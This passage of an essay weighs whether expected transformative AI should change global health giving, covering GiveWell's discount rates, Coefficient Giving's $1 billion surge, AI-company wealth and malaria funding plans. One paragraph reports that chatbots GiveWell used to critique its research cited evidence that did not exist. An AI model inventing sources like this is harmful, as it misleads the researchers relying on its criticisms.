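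He did not think this excused GiveWell. He said its investigation had been too shallow for such an important idea, and that an ideal GiveWell would have spent a year on it or paid the critics to come back with something better. In 2020 he had said growth was on the agenda, but three years later GiveWell had still not looked at it properly. He called its habit of sticking to what it knows perhaps its greatest strength and its greatest weakness. The delay in examining growth is better evidence of a bias towards the measurable than anything in GiveWell's treatment of StrongMinds.

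By the standard Hassenfeld set for growth, GiveWell should also examine AI risk seriously before deciding not to work on it. He has a better excuse for not doing so than he had with growth, because Open Philanthropy took that work with it when it left GiveWell, and he has helped oversee it since. He can say with some justification that the people best placed to study AI risk are already doing so, and that he knows who they are.

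## Does the prospect of transformative AI change the case for global health giving?

People who expect transformative AI within a few years have drawn two conclusions about health giving that seem to conflict. Some say it is worth less than it looks, because AI will soon either end poverty or cause a catastrophe. Others say that health donors should give soon. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) uses the first group's reasoning to support the second group's conclusion. ScienceMon, a biologist who has pledged to donate, argued for giving now because there will be no chance to help anyone in 2040 if superintelligence goes horribly, and nobody will need much help by then if it goes wonderfully.

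A donor can accept both conclusions, because health giving can lose value relative to other causes, such as AI safety, and still do more good now than in ten years' time.

### Would AI have saved the child anyway?

One calculation that effective altruists have discussed estimates how much the prospect of transformative AI reduces the value of a donation that saves a child's life for $4,000. It assigns a 71.3% chance that human-level AI does not arrive within the next few years, in which case the donation keeps its full value. It assigns a 28.5% chance that AI arrives, goes well, and soon ends malaria and poverty. The child would then have survived anyway, so the donation keeps perhaps 10% of its value. In the remaining 0.2% of cases, a catastrophe kills the child about two years later, and the donation keeps 3%. The weighted average is 74%, which raises the real cost of saving a life to about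 $5,400.

The 10% is a guess, and it is much too low. A net hung today prevents deaths over about the next two years. AI makes the donation redundant only if its benefits reach a village in Guinea before a child there would have fallen ill. If the donation keeps its full value when AI goes well, only the 0.2% chance of catastrophe reduces its expected value, and the cost of saving a life rises from $4,000 to about $4,008.

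A reader replying to *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a 2022 critique, said that saving a life could be worth more if AI makes lives longer and better. The same reader suggested discounting life-saving programmes only by the chance of a global catastrophe. That chance could be far above 0.2%. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that everyone will die in the next few years should take almost 20% off the value of a bed net.

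Even a discount of that size does little to settle the choice between health and AI safety. If nets were worth a quarter less, Todd's factor of 100 in favour of AI risk would rise only to about 133. Short timelines affect the comparison mainly by making safety work more urgent.

### Benefits that take decades

Deworming is more vulnerable, because much of its value comes from treated children earning more as adults. GiveWell reduces the value of future income by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. In 2022 the rate was 4%, of which 1.4 percentage points covered the chance that a catastrophe, political instability or a change in the economy would eliminate the expected benefit.

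The 2022 critique argued that 1.4 points was too low for anyone who took AI forecasts seriously. Ajeya Cotra, a prominent forecaster, then put the chance of transformative AI by 2040, 18 years away, at 50%. If the chance is the same every year, it is about 3.8% a year, because (1 − 0.038)^18 ≈ 0.5. A survey of 738 experts had a median date of 2059, which gives 1.9% a year. Leaving some room for other upheavals, the critique tried total discount rates of 7% and 5%. At 4%, $100 earned in 20 years counts as $46 today, and at 7% it counts as $26. The 7% rate cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming charities by about 45%, and the 5% rate cut it by 19%.

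Estimates for nets and malaria medicine are less sensitive to the discount rate. *GiveWell misuses discount rates* quotes GiveWell as saying that it discounts later gains, such as higher earnings, but not the benefit of preventing deaths. When a donor asked about a 10% rate, GiveWell's staff said they did not expect it to change their list of top charities.

The case for a higher discount rate also depends on AI making extra income less useful to poor people or stopping them from receiving it, and AI might do neither. Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* describes one future in which AI takes over call-centre and software work and factories move back to rich countries, so poor countries lose their usual route to growth. People there would need extra income more than they do now, though healthier workers might also find it harder to earn.

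### Spending a fixed budget sooner

The argument for hurrying has already influenced a very large donation. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced that the funder was raising its commitment for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. The funder called the increase a "one-off surge", though in November it promised another $3.5 billion for the next two years.

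It wanted to fund more of the cheapest ways to save lives now, mainly because it expected Good Ventures and other donors to have much more to give in future and to use up those opportunities. Charities also need time to hire and expand before they can use larger sums well.

AI was "a secondary factor" in Coefficient Giving's decision to spend its health money faster. Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if the world handles it safely, could make everyone much richer and reduce the need for health giving. It concludes that the more likely and the closer such AI is, the faster a funder should spend "a fixed pot" of health money. Berger and Reid, who lead this work, have different timelines, and the post gives no date or probability. A third reason was that Good Ventures has long preferred to spend faster.

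A hypothetical foundation can spend $100 million on malaria nets now, or invest it for ten years at 5% a year after inflation and have $163 million.

- If there is a 30% chance that AI will have removed the need for nets by then, waiting is worth $114 million on average, which is still better than spending now.
- If there is no AI but new donors have pushed up the cost of saving a life by half, waiting is worth $109 million at today's costs.
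- If both apply, waiting is worth only $76 million, and the foundation should spend now.

The example counts a life saved in 2036 the same as a life saved today. With these numbers, neither AI nor rising costs would be enough alone, so it makes sense that Coefficient Giving doesn't base its decision on AI timelines.

It had separate reasons for choosing GiveWell. It was lowering its own standard for health grants, from saving a year of healthy life for $50 to saving one for $100. The new standard is about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, and GiveWell was still turning down anything below 6 times, so moving money to GiveWell would do more good. GiveWell can also use a lot of money, since it mostly funds the delivery of health programmes, which is easier to expand than research or advocacy.

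None of this shows that the money should go to health. In *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, Dalva called the decision bad because the same money would probably achieve more over ten years in AI, biosecurity or several other causes. Someone replied that Coefficient Giving has far more than $1 billion to give away, so funding health may not have reduced funding for anything else. Coefficient Giving does say it is rapidly expanding its AI work. But if health and AI did compete for money, an argument about how fast to spend a fixed health budget wouldn't address Dalva's objection.

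Coefficient Giving has cited AI as a reason to spend faster, but it acknowledges that most of its health and growth work does not take transformative AI into account. In summer 2026 it invited proposals to address this and expected to spend $10–30 million on them, at most 3% of what it was giving through GiveWell that year. It wanted projects such as building clinical trial capacity in poor countries before AI-designed treatments arrive, or finding ways to tax economies where fewer people work. It did not want new AI tools for health, and it left catastrophic risks to another fund. One suggested project, for under $100,000, was to work out how cost-effectiveness estimates should change if transformative AI is coming.

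### Money from AI companies

Coefficient Giving said its forecast of future funding depended on "some extremely volatile assets", without saying which. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a commentary by an adviser to donors, took this to mean AI wealth and concluded that AI wealth and short timelines were "now setting budgets for bednets". The guess about the assets is probably right, but the conclusion overstates the role of timelines, and the $1 billion need not be AI money. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) traces Moskovitz's wealth to Facebook and to Asana, a maker of project-management software. The prospect of new AI fortunes seems to have persuaded Moskovitz and his wife to spend their existing fortune faster.

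Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many employees will become millionaires, though they can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Berger told Semafor that giving from Anthropic and OpenAI money might reach about $40 billion a year if both companies went public and donors spent a tenth of the money each year.

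It is uncertain how much of this will go to global health causes such as malaria nets. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) forecasts the amount by multiplying three uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share that goes to charity soon, and the share of those donations that goes to global health. If Anthropic's founders gave away a tenth of their $112 billion each year and a tenth of that went to global health, global health would receive $1.1 billion a year. If the shares lost half their value and only a twentieth of the donations went to global health, it would receive $280 million a year. Coefficient Giving thinks the amount is as likely to be much more than it expects as to be little or nothing.

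The most direct link on record between AI investments and global health funding involves one of GiveWell's top charities. In October 2026, Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that the charity would receive part of the proceeds if those investments pay off. GiveWell has been less specific. In July, its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) predicted that there "will be substantial new philanthropic resources" in the coming years. By September, GiveWell (2026) had softened this to "may be". Neither GiveWell page mentions AI companies.

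GiveWell has already lowered its standards a little because it expects more money. Early in 2026 it cut the minimum cost-effectiveness for a grant from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, which it thought might allow about $90 million of extra grants that year. The weakest grant it will now make does a quarter less good per dollar than before. This reduction is about as large as the discount in the calculation about AI timelines, and much better founded, although most of GiveWell's grants are still well above the minimum.

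### GiveWell's plans to 2032

GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. (The $427 million in its metrics report comes from a slightly different way of counting.) In August 2026 it announced its largest grant ever, $276 million for about 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2027 to 2029. It thinks that half of the nets would not otherwise have reached anyone, and that the grant will avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100.

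GiveWell aims to grant at least $2.5 billion in new malaria funding from 2027 through 2032, and possibly several times that. The minimum averages $417 million a year, almost as much as GiveWell spent in total in 2025. It also expects to grant more than $1 billion to other programmes in 2027.

Many people who work on AI expect it to change the world before 2032. GiveWell says the malaria total will depend on how much money it has, whether good programmes can grow, whether governments want them, and how malaria compares with its other options. It doesn't mention AI, and neither GiveWell nor Hassenfeld appears to have said elsewhere how AI timelines affect the plan.

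GiveWell's publications on AI treat it as a tool. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes how GiveWell staff asked chatbots to find weaknesses in its research on six areas: nets, seasonal malaria medicine, malaria vaccines, water chlorination, malnutrition and syphilis. A model summarised the academic literature, listed 20 to 30 possible criticisms and kept the best 15 or so, which researchers then checked. Each report took about 75 minutes of staff time. Roughly 85% of the criticisms were not useful, and some cited evidence that did not exist, such as focus groups in Kenya and Malawi. But one was that better housing might explain some of the fall in malaria that GiveWell credits to nets, and the staff thought that worth looking into. By December 2025, their impression was that newer models got about 30% right. GiveWell has since developed an AI tool to check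 its work for errors.

Its silence about timelines may not matter much for the nets. In *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, someone who works for the Against Malaria Foundation, speaking personally, says that timelines make no difference to the day-to-day job. The foundation monitors vaccines, new insecticides and gene drives (genetic changes that spread through wild mosquitoes), and would adapt to AI when it came. GiveWell can adapt too, because $2.5 billion is a target and it chooses its grants as it goes. A fall in AI share prices might disrupt the plan sooner than a breakthrough in AI would.

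If AI did produce much better malaria drugs or vaccines by 2030, somebody would still have to get them approved and deliver them to remote villages, and Coefficient Giving expects those steps to become the main obstacles. GiveWell's experience of paying for delivery would then be more useful than it is now. Its research into newer ways of preventing malaria is the work most likely to go to waste, since AI might find better methods before GiveWell is ready to pay for large-scale use of the ones it is studying.
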